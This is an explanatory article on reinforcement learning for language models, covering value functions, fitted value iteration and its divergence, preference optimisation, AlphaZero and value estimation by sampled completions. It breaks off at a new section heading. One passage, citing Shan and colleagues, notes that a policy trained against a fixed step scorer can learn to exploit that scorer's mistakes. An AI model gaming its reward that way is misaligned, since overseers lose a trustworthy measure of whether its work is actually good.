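# Language models as value functions and reward signals in iterative self-improvement

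## What are rewards and values, and where does a language model come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number called a reward that measures how well the attempt went, and changes its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. Since the final result often comes late, most methods also estimate along the way how promising the current situation is. This estimate is called a value. Researchers now use large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of text, to supply both rewards and values. They then train a language model, often the same one, on the results. Repeating these steps is called iterative self-improvement.

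### States, actions and rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation the thermostat must respond to, here the current temperature. An *action* is one of its choices, heater on or heater off. The *transition* is the step to the next state, which depends on the action and on the physics of the room. The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action, 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, for instance "on below 70°F, off above". A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

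A learner tries to maximise its reward over time. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward k steps away weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting favours early rewards and keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. If every reward is at most $R_{max}$, the return is at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.

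The *value* of a state is the expected, or average, return from that state, and a *value function* assigns a value to every state. The value depends on the policy, because the policy affects what happens next. A cold room has a higher value under a policy that turns the heater on than under one that leaves it off. The optimal value function, usually written V\*, gives the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from each state.

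All of this assumes that the state is a *Markov state*, which contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Temperature alone would be enough if the heater warmed the room immediately. With a slow radiator, the state would also have to include how hot the pipes are, or a long enough record of heater settings to work that out, because a room at 68°F with hot pipes will be warmer ten minutes later than one at 68°F with cold pipes. A *Markov decision process* is a decision problem whose states have this property. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, define it by its set of states, set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and γ.

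### Computing values by repetition

If the transitions and rewards are available, one can compute the optimal values without any trial and error. The tool is the *Bellman update*,

$$V(s) = \max_a \,[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,],$$

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. (If chance plays a part in the transition, the average value of the possible next states takes the place of V(s′).) For each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the place where the action leads, and keep the best total. *Value iteration* applies this update to every state, then starts over with the new values. One pass through all the states is a sweep.

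In a chain of two states and a goal, the only move from $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, and the only move from $s_1$ leads to the goal, where the task ends. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, the other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9. All values start at zero. In the first sweep, $s_1$ gets 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The state $s_0$ gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because each sweep uses the old values and the old value of $s_1$ was zero. In the second sweep, $s_0$ gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and $s_1$ stays at 1. A third sweep changes nothing. Each sweep extends the effect of the reward back by one state, and the value falls by a tenth with each extra step from the goal.

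Repeated sweeps converge to the correct values from any starting guess. Suppose that no current estimate is wrong by more than e. The update uses the exact reward, and its only source of error, V(s′), is multiplied by γ. The total for each action is therefore off by at most γe, and so is the largest of those totals, which becomes the new estimate. Each sweep thus multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Munos and Szepesvári state this formally: the Bellman update is a *contraction*, and its only fixed point is V\*. In the chain, the largest error falls from 1 to 0.9 in the first sweep, exactly matching the bound, and to 0 in the second. At γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are guaranteed to cut the largest error to a tenth of its initial size or less. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires 230 sweeps.

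*Policy iteration* reaches the same optimum by repeating two steps until the policy stops changing. It first computes the value function of the current policy. It then changes the policy to pick, in every state, the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted value of the next state.

Both procedures need an exact entry for every state. When there are too many states for that, practitioners update a sample of them and fit a function to the results, but the simple convergence argument then no longer applies.

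### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, then appends one drawn at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a decision process in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, with 32,000 to 128,000 possible actions at every step. The next-token probabilities are already a policy, so nobody has to build a separate one.

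*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the remaining parts. The first state is the prompt, and each transition deterministically appends the chosen token. A special token ends the response and leads to a final state with no further reward. The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score of the whole response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same setup, except that a response also ends when it reaches a maximum length. Both papers set γ to 1, so a correct answer is worth as much after two thousand tokens as after twenty.

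The shrinking argument doesn't apply at γ = 1, because multiplying by 1 shrinks nothing. The values can still be computed in principle, because responses have a maximum length. Each sweep moves reward back one token, so every value would be exact after as many sweeps as the longest response has tokens. But even one sweep is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has more than 30 trillion three-token continuations.

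The Markov property, however, is easy to satisfy. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with the word "brown" just before "fox". The token "brown" alone is not a Markov state because it lacks the history, but the whole context is, as long as it fits into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once.

Tokens are only one possible unit of action. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats each whole reasoning step as an action, so the state is the question followed by the steps so far. For a program that operates a web browser, the natural action is a click or a typed entry. Lambert describes the coarsest option, common in practice, of treating the entire answer as one action.

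| Action | State | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Prompt and all tokens so far | Appends the token |
| One reasoning step | Question and all steps so far | Appends the step |
| One click or typed entry | Current page and the history | The website responds |
| The whole answer | Prompt | None: the episode ends |

If the whole answer is a single action, there are no half-finished states, and the only thing left to forecast is how well the model will do on a given prompt. In the web case, the next state also depends on the site, parts of which are hidden. An item can sell out between two clicks without the page or the history showing it. Conversations of several exchanges are similar, because the user's replies become part of the transition. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) keeps its transitions deterministic by considering only one exchange between user and model.

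### How training changes the model

There are two ways to change a language model's behaviour. *Prompting* changes the input text but not the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by further training. Before any fine-tuning, a large model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer and stop. Lambert shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the beginning of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties.

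The simplest fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses of its own and each response gets a score. The update then makes the tokens of responses that score above a baseline more probable and the tokens of those that score below it less probable. In one scheme that Han and Hu describe, the baseline for each response is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. If four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one counts as +1 and each failure as −1/3. If all four succeed, each counts as zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

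*Preference optimisation* needs only pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Lambert sets out the derivation in full. It starts from a policy that should earn a high reward r but pays a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{ref}$, normally a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The policy that best balances the two is

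$$\pi^*(y|x) = \tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Turn this around and the reward becomes a statement about probabilities: r = β log(π\*/$\pi_{ref}$) + β log Z(x). Now assume, with the *Bradley–Terry model*, that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the S-shaped function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In that difference Z(x) cancels, and the loss to minimise for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

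$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

This method uses no separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer only relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text that resembles neither answer. How much this matters in practice is poorly understood.

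Scores and preference labels can come from people or from a language model. Engineers can prompt the model directly to act as a *judge*, giving it instructions, a question and one or two answers, and read the verdict from the text it writes. Alternatively, they can attach a new output layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, and train the model on pairs of answers so that the better answer gets the higher number. The result is called a *reward model*.

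### Forecasts and scores

A reward signal scores what the policy has already done, while a value function predicts how much reward will follow from an unfinished state. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a single number and the same network can serve as either.

If a half-written solution to a mathematics problem is correct so far but the hard part is still to come, its value is low for a weak model, which will probably fail from there, and high for a strong one. Once the solution is complete, a reward for correctness doesn't depend on which model wrote it. A value function, however, belongs to a particular policy and goes out of date when training changes that policy. Lambert explains that this is why its training targets usually come from fresh attempts by the current model.

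The distinction between reward models and value functions is not always sharp. Lambert also describes *outcome reward models*, which predict at every token whether the answer will be correct. That is very close to a value function with γ = 1, but an outcome reward model is trained on a fixed collection of labeled answers, regardless of who or what wrote them.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured how much a model's performance on the two jobs can differ. Working at Meta, he trained ordinary reward models from seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested how often each picked the better of two answers. They were right 84 to 94% of the time on complete answers, but only 48 to 60% of the time when given just the first half of each answer, where chance is 50%. Some drop is inevitable, since an answer can go wrong in its second half, but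 most of this drop was avoidable, at least for the larger models. Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss, one that pulls the score at each token towards the final score and one that pulls it towards the score at the next token. (The second is related to the Bellman update, with γ = 1, no reward before the end, and no maximum over actions.) With these terms, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9% on half answers and lost no accuracy on complete ones, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 57.6% on half answers.

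One of Nikulkov's examples is a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be. The modified model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow, while the ordinary model's score fluctuates throughout. In Nikulkov's tests, even the modified model's scores were only approximate forecasts. They also apply to continuations like those in the training data, which a policy partway through training may no longer produce.

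A lot of current training uses no value function. Han and Hu explain that learning one would mean learning a forecast for every possible prefix, which is often difficult. Schemes that compare a group of answers instead use an answer's final score for every token in it. This makes credit coarse, because a wrong step that the model later corrected gets the same encouragement as the correction.

### The loop, and what enters it

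A self-improvement loop has four steps. The model generates full or partial answers to a set of prompts. An evaluator assigns them scores, preferences or forecasts. Training updates the model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Then the updated model generates again, and because it writes differently from its predecessor, the evaluator may receive kinds of text that are new to it.

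In every round, the thermostat gets new information from outside by measuring whether the room reached 70°F. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT, gets its outside information from people. Lambert reports that the comparisons used for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate forerunner at OpenAI, covered about 33,000 prompts. In mathematics and programming, the information can come from a known answer or a set of tests. When the evaluator is a language model with no answer key, the outside sources are harder to find. Someone chose the prompts and wrote the judge's instructions, and perhaps a developer used a test with known answers to decide which round to keep. The model's original training text also came from outside, but before the first round, and both the answers and the verdicts draw on it. This raises the question of what the tenth round can add to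 the first if the same network writes the answers and grades them.

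## What goes wrong when values are fitted from examples instead of stored in a table?

A table of values has a separate entry for every state, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. Large problems have too many states for a table. A Tetris board has 200 squares, each full or empty, and seven kinds of piece can be falling, which makes about $10^{61}$ conceivable states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, reduced each state to two numbers, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, and used one value for each of the 4,221 combinations. A neural network generalises more freely because it computes every state's value from one shared set of weights. It gives a value to states absent from the training data, but any adjustment for one state also changes the values of others.

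Ordinary curve fitting has the same side effect, but it is manageable there because the correct answers are fixed and known. When fitting values, the correct answers are unknown. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that ideal training data would pair each state with the return that follows it under optimal control, but collecting such data requires already knowing how to control the system optimally. The targets are therefore computed from the current estimates, a practice known as *bootstrapping*, so any error in one round's fit carries into the next round's targets.

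### Fitted value iteration, step by step

In the version that Munos and Szepesvári analyse, the user supplies a distribution μ from which to draw states, a set F of candidate functions (for instance, everything a given network can compute as its weights vary), a starting function $V_0$, and a simulator that can start from any state. One round turns $V_k$ into $V_{k+1}$:

1. Draw N states from μ.
2. For each of these states and each action, run the simulator for one step, M times over, and record the reward and the next state.
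3. For each action, average the reward plus γ times $V_k$ of the next state over the M runs. The largest of these averages is the state's target.
4. Pick as $V_{k+1}$ the function in F with the smallest total error on the N targets, usually the squared error.

In symbols, the target for a sampled state $x_i$ is

$$\hat V(x_i) = \max_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\, r_j + \gamma V_k(y_j)\,\right],$$

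where $r_j$ and $y_j$ are the reward and next state in run j of action a. After K rounds, the learner acts by the *greedy policy*: in every state it takes the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted $V_K$.

With 1,000 states, five actions and ten runs per state-action pair, a round takes 50,000 simulated steps. One can draw fresh samples every round or reuse the same ones throughout. Munos and Szepesvári find that reuse does little damage, even though the same sampling errors enter every round. When γ is close to 1, their analysis even favours reuse for a given total number of samples, because a long horizon needs many rounds (on the order of 1/(1−γ)) and drawing fresh samples would leave few for each round.

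Many real systems can't be restarted from a chosen state. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, work instead from a log of records, each containing a state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$. Their method, *fitted Q-iteration*, estimates $Q(s, a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In each round, every record gets the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')$, and any regression method can fit the next Q to these targets. The system can then choose actions by comparing Q-values, without a simulator. *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, describes a real car that learned this way to steer along a GPS course. The car learned only from actual driving data, using a small neural network and five steering angles.

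### Two states, no reward, and values that explode

Fitting values from examples can fail, even though it worked for the car. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a failing example small enough to work through by hand. It has two states. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. There are no choices and every reward is zero, so the true value of each state is zero.

The approximation has a single weight, w. The feature is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. Both estimates are exactly right when w = 0.

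Start at w = 1 with γ = 0.9. Both states lead to state 2, whose estimated value is 2, so both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No w can make w and 2w both equal to 1.8, and least squares settles on w = 1.08. The fitted values are then 1.08 for state 1, which is too low for its target, and 2.16 for state 2, which is too high. Only state 2's value matters for the next targets, and it has just risen from 2 to 2.16. For a general w, the new weight w′ minimises

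$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives w′ = (6γ/5)w. At γ = 0.9 the weight grows by a factor of 1.08 per round, or about 47-fold in 50 rounds. For any γ above 5/6 it grows without limit.

Fitted value iteration fails to converge in this example because the fit overshoots in one state and the update then copies that state's value to every state. The example has no noise, the procedure covers every state and computes every backup exactly, and the function class contains the true values. Plain value iteration with a table would converge.

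One remedy is to weight each state in the fit by the time the learner spends there. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* describes a learner that starts in state 1 and spends one step there, then γ/(1−γ) = 9 discounted steps in state 2. If errors in state 2 count nine times as much, the fit stays close to state 2's target, the factor per round drops to about 0.92, and w shrinks to about 0.02 after 50 rounds. (At γ = 0.9, any weight above 2 on state 2 is enough.) Such weighting ensures convergence for a fixed policy and a linear function like this one, but not for more general functions such as neural networks.

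Convergence also isn't guaranteed when the policy changes during learning, because a new policy visits different states. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample in which a learner chooses at the start between an upper and a lower path. The last step carries a penalty of 1 on the upper path and 2 on the lower, but the approximation forces both last steps to share one value. While the upper path looks better, the learner mostly incurs the penalty of 1, and the shared penalty estimate falls. Once the lower path looks better, the learner mostly incurs the penalty of 2, and the estimate rises. Because the value is shared, neither path stays preferred, and the estimate oscillates forever. The paper shows that in cases like this one the oscillation stays within a bounded region around the correct values. The estimate would converge if the exploration policy were fixed.

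Van Roy later studied value iteration in which groups of states share a value, and found better loss bounds when each state is weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it in the long run. But that policy isn't available until the procedure is over.

### Fits that never expand a difference

The convergence proof for tables relies on the fact that the Bellman update multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, examined how the fitting step changes this difference. A fit is a *nonexpansion* if, whenever two sets of targets differ by at most d in every state, the fitted functions also differ by at most d everywhere. A Bellman update followed by such a fit still multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, so the procedure converges to the same function from any starting point.

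The line in the two-state example fails this test. Targets of 0 and 0 give values of 0 and 0, while targets of 1.8 and 1.8 give 1.08 and 2.16, so the largest difference grows from 1.8 to 2.16. The fit can multiply differences by 1.2 and the update multiplies them by 0.9, which gives a combined factor of 1.08, the same factor as before.

*Averagers* are the main family of safe fits. An averager computes each fitted value as a weighted average of the targets, with weights that are never negative, add up to at most 1, and stay the same from round to round. If no target moves by more than d, no fitted value does either. Taking the mean target of the k nearest sampled states is an averager, and so is interpolating between grid points. Giving a group of states one shared value is also an averager if the weights within the group are fixed, which they aren't in Gordon's oscillating example. If the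 two states in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example share one value v, both targets are γv, the fit returns γv, and v goes to zero at the rate of ordinary value iteration.

An averager, unlike a sloping line, never produces a value outside the range of its targets. This protects it from divergence but also makes it a fairly weak class of function. Ernst and colleagues saw this trade-off in experiments with collections of regression trees. Totally randomised trees, whose structure ignores the targets, gave good results with guaranteed convergence. Extremely randomised trees, which take the targets into account, were more accurate but had no convergence guarantee. A neural network trained by least squares also lacks this guarantee because it is not an averager.

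Convergence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gordon describes an approximate algorithm for one environment as an exact algorithm for a different environment. With a grid, for example, the procedure finds the exact values for a simplified problem whose only states are the grid points. How accurate those values are for the original problem depends on how much the simplification left out.

### How much reward can the errors cost?

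Suppose that someone has obtained an estimate of the optimal values that is off by at most ε in every state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the greedy policy for this estimate loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the optimal policy, from any starting state. The argument is short. The greedy policy takes a worse action only if the estimates make it look at least as good as the best one. At most, the estimate is ε too high after the worse action and ε too low after the best one, and both errors are discounted by γ. A single choice can therefore cost no more than 2γε. The same loss can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum of all these losses is 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound.

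Fitted value iteration doesn't start with an accurate estimate. It makes a new error of up to ε in each round, while the errors of earlier rounds shrink by γ per round. In the long run they add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). Putting this in place of ε in Singh and Yee's formula gives the classical bound for approximate value iteration,

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second factor of 1/(1−γ) makes a large difference. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

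| γ | Highest possible return | Loss bound if the final estimate is off by 0.01 | Loss bound if every round is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 19,980 |

A bound is vacuous when it exceeds the highest possible return, since no policy can lose more than that. The bound in the last column is vacuous by γ = 0.99. The bound for repeated fitting becomes vacuous once the error per round reaches (1−γ)/(2γ) times the largest reward, a factor of about 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The bound for a single estimate stays informative at much larger errors when rewards can arrive at every step. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, however, no return can exceed 1, and this bound becomes vacuous at the same errors as the bound for repeated fitting.

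At γ = 1, the usual setting for text, both formulas divide by zero. If the task ends after at most H steps, we can add up the errors directly. An estimate made h steps before the end can be off by up to hε, and greedy choices lose at most H(H−1)ε in total. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens with a single reward of 1 at the end, this bound is informative only if the error per round, ε, stays below about one millionth.

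These are worst cases, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suspect that real applications seldom come near them. For grouped states, they prove a bound with the same (1−γ)² in the denominator, where ε is the largest spread of optimal values within a group, and give an example that attains it exactly. Their own Tetris player used γ = 0.9999. The highest possible return, with every piece clearing four rows, would be 40,000, so the bound would be informative only if the optimal values within each group differed by less than about 0.0002 rows. Such formulas are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting performance.

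Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in return can still mean complete failure at the task. If the goal is 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, reaching it is worth only about 0.006 at the start, so a policy that never gets there loses almost no return.

### Average errors and where the policy goes

The bounds so far require a limit on the error in the worst state. Training minimises the average error over sampled states, which can be low even when the error in a few states is very large. Munos and Szepesvári prove a bound that uses average error instead, but it also depends on two other quantities.

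The *inherent Bellman error* measures how well the set F fits the problem's own updates. Take any function f in F and apply the exact Bellman update T to it. The result, Tf, usually lies outside F, so find the function in F that comes closest. The inherent Bellman error is the largest such distance over all f in F:

$$d_{p,\mu}(TF, F) = \sup_{f \in F}\ \inf_{g \in F}\ \lVert g - Tf \rVert_{p,\mu}.$$

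The norm on the right is an average over states drawn from μ. With p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, and larger p puts more weight on large errors.

A set of functions can contain the optimal values without meeting this requirement. In the two-state example, F contains the optimal values, but its inherent Bellman error is infinite because the fitting error grows in proportion to w, which has no upper limit. The best fit misses the two targets by 0.72 and 0.36 at w = 1, and by 720 and 360 at w = 1,000. Enlarging F does not always reduce the inherent Bellman error, since a larger set allows closer fits but also contains more functions whose updates must be fitted.

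The second quantity, *concentrability*, measures how far a policy can move away from the states used in training. Let ρ be the distribution of states in which the finished policy will start. Let any sequence of policies act for m steps from there, and compare the probability of ending up in each part of the state space with its probability under μ. The largest possible ratio is c(m). The coefficient in the theorem is a weighted average of these ratios,

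$$C_{\rho,\mu} = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m \ge 1} m\,\gamma^{m-1} c(m),$$

with weights that add up to 1. If μ is uniform over 1,000 states and some policy can steer with certainty into any one of them, the ratio is 1,000. That state made up a thousandth of the training average, and the policy may spend all its time there. When transitions are so noisy that no policy can steer precisely, the coefficient stays small.

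The theorem then states that, with enough sampled states, simulator runs and rounds, the final greedy policy $\pi_K$ satisfies

$$\lVert V^* - V^{\pi_K} \rVert_{p,\rho} \ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C_{\rho,\mu}^{1/p}\, d_{p,\mu}(TF,F) + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1−δ. Here ε is a tolerance that the user chooses, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in 1/ε. In words, the average loss is at most the classical factor, times a penalty for visiting states that training neglected, times the misfit between the function class and the problem, plus a remainder that more data can make as small as desired. For p = 2 and a coefficient of 1,000, the penalty is about 32.

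More data does not reduce the first term. To remove that term as well, F has to grow with the data, and Munos and Szepesvári prove that this works when rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state. But convergence is slow. With p = 2, their bound on the sampling error falls with the sixth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. The comparable bound for ordinary regression falls with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

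### The maximum favours estimates that are too high

The maximum in step 3 is one reason for that extra sampling. If two actions are equally good but sampling noise makes one look better, the maximum selects that one. The average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, so even unbiased noise leads to targets that are too high. Munos and Szepesvári's procedure uses M repeated runs to reduce this bias.

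Repeated runs can't average out errors in the fitted function itself. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose that n actions are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent error anywhere between −ε and ε with equal probability. One update then overestimates the value by

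$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.06. If one action is so much better than the rest that the error ranges don't overlap, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less trouble in games, where good moves are often few, than in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful. Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, since a network often makes similar errors for similar actions, and a shared error gives the maximum less to exploit.

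Over many steps, the bias can reverse the ordering of states. If the goal is worth 1, the state just before it has value 1, and the state one step further back should have value γ. An overestimating update instead gives that further state γ(1 + c), where c = ε(n−1)/(n+1) and n is the number of actions. For five actions and ε = 0.1, this exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.9375, so moving away from the goal looks like progress. The problem gets worse further from the goal, because discounting leaves only tiny differences between the values of neighbouring states. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that on a 60-step path with five actions, ε has to stay below 0.00943, under 1% of the goal's reward, even if all values nearer the goal are already correct.

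One experiment fitted values for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, earning 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Even with the best of the six approximation methods tested, learning failed completely at a discount factor of γ = 0.98. In a less successful setup, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in this task could be higher than 1.

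The same thing happens with costs, where the learner takes a minimum and so favors estimates that are too low. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* reproduces an experiment by Boyan and Moore in which a learner crosses a square to a goal in one corner. The true cost is a linear function of position, so the quadratic functions used for the fit could represent it exactly. But the fitted quadratic fell to zero at the goal and stayed flat in the middle, which made it dip too low in the opposite corner. One-step lookahead then made walking away from the goal appear to lower the cost, which pushed the estimates down further. By round 127 they were hundreds below zero, although no cost in the task is negative. The procedure converged when the values were stored in a table.

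The chapter recommends including goal states in the data and fixing them at their known values instead of fitting those values. It also recommends giving bad or impossible states a large fixed cost so that their estimates can't grow to infinity. In the two-state example, fixing one state's value is enough. If the programmer treats state 2 as the end of the task and sets its value to 0, both targets are 0 and the first fit gives w = 0.

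Fixing the values of final states to known outcomes matters even more without discounting. If γ = 1, adding 10 to the value of every unfinished state leaves most updates perfectly consistent with each other. The error shows up only in updates next to a final state, and only if that state's value is known. When a language model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, checking the finished solution provides that value. Self-taught lookahead trains a language model on values from its own lookahead without any reward, so it has no true outcomes to use for this.

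### Search, imitation and the final result

Policy iteration fits the values of a fixed policy before changing the policy, so the value estimates don't involve a maximum. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* calls this the more stable approach and notes that many practical systems favour it. But values can still grow without bound under a fixed policy, as they do in the two-state example, which has no choices.

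*Learning Near-Optimal Policies with Bellman-Residual Minimization Based Fitted Policy Iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) gives a guarantee for a version of fitted policy iteration that learns from one long recording of another policy. If the recording covers the state space well enough, the error falls with the fourth root of its length, down to a limit set by the class of functions used to fit the values. That class has to be suitable for evaluating every policy the algorithm produces, and if it fails for even one of them, the final policy can be very poor.

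A more direct way to avoid compounding errors is to stop bootstrapping. The current policy plays from a given state to the end, and the total reward it receives becomes the target. Thrun and Schwartz recommended a partial version of this, mixing observed rewards into the targets to dilute the overestimates. Full playouts are slow and noisy, since a single lucky move can decide a game, but on average they give the correct value for the policy that played them.

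Two methods from 2017 combined such outcomes with search. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced one of them, *expert iteration*, on the board game Hex. A tree search (the "expert") chooses moves by exploring many possible continuations, and a neural network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate those choices. The search is slow but plays better than the network alone. The trained network then guides the next search, which plays better still, and the cycle repeats.

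DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess, shogi and Go, starting from random play. Its network has two outputs for each position: a probability for every legal move, and a forecast v of the result between −1 (loss) and 1 (win). Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations that extend a tree of continuations. The move probabilities suggest where to look, and the forecasts evaluate the new positions at the edge of the tree. Moves that turn out well get more simulations, so the shares of simulations, written π, usually form a better policy than the network's own probabilities p. The program plays both sides of the game to the end and records the result z. Training then minimises, for each position,

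$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term fits the policy to the search, and the first fits the forecast to the result of the game. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero defeated a champion program in each of the three games.

This is approximate policy iteration, with the search as the improvement step. Forecast errors can still mislead the search into choosing a bad move, but the target for v is z, which comes from the rules of the game and not from another forecast. Because the search favours positions with high forecasts, it steers towards those the network overrates. The program then loses games from these positions, and the losses lower the forecasts in the next round of training. No theorem guarantees that this converges with a large neural network, and positions that self-play never reaches get no correction. The method also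 requires a simulator that can try any move and undo it, and rules that determine who has won.

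## How can a language model estimate the value of an unfinished task?

AlphaZero can look ahead because the rules of a board game let it simulate future moves. A language model can similarly be given a half-written solution and continue from there, a little differently each time. The most direct way to estimate the value of an unfinished task is therefore to have the model finish it several times from the same point and count the successes. This is slow, so researchers also train networks to predict the count, have models write an evaluation in words, or ask a model for the probability of success.

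Some of these estimates are based on observed outcomes, and others are based on further estimates. Using further estimates is called bootstrapping, and it creates a risk that errors can compound. All the methods depend on a true reward, such as a known answer or a passed test, but they use it at different points.

### Finishing the task many times

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on mathematics problems with known answers. They divided each solution into reasoning steps. Before each step, the current model wrote nine completions, and a program compared their final answers with the known one. The share of correct answers was the value at that point. A step's credit was the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine completions succeeded before a step and eight of nine after it, every token in the step got a credit of +5/9.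 The target was an observed outcome, since every completion ran to a final answer that the program checked.

Like full playouts in a game, these estimates are noisy. At a true value of 0.5, an estimate from nine completions is typically off by about 0.17. The noise shrinks to zero as success or failure becomes certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 completions from each point as a stand-in for the true value, and found that 70 to 90% of their estimates were within 0.05 of it. An estimate from nine completions can't be that close to 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most points in these solutions must therefore have had a chance of success near 0 or 1, which fits the paper's finding that most reasoning steps barely change that chance.

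Estimating value this way requires generating extra text. A solution of 20 steps needs 180 additional completions, and training iterations took up to twice as long as with a conventional method for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Even so, better credit assignment let the larger model match the conventional method's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, and the smaller one in a third.

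Math-Shepherd (2023) used similar counts as training data. It labelled each step by whether completions from that step reached the known answer, then trained a separate model on these labels, so that scoring a new step no longer required sampling. A 2024 successor needed fewer completions because it searched for the first wrong step. If completions from the middle of a failed solution still succeed, the mistake comes later, so the search can skip the first half.

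Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, object that such step scorers stay fixed while the policy changes, and that a policy trained to maximise their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes. They consider value estimates safer because a value serves only as a baseline for judging the actual result. A wrong baseline adds noise but doesn't change what the policy learns on average. This argument holds fully only if the credit comes from the actual result. If later value estimates replace that result, their errors do affect what the policy learns on average.

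Sampling also requires a task that can be rewound. A program can restore a half-written proof, but it can't take back a message sent to a customer. GiGPO, another method that Shan and colleagues mention, uses states that recur across attempts in tasks with many turns. If several attempts reach the same web page, their final results provide an estimate of that page's value without extra completions.

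### A critic trained on outcomes

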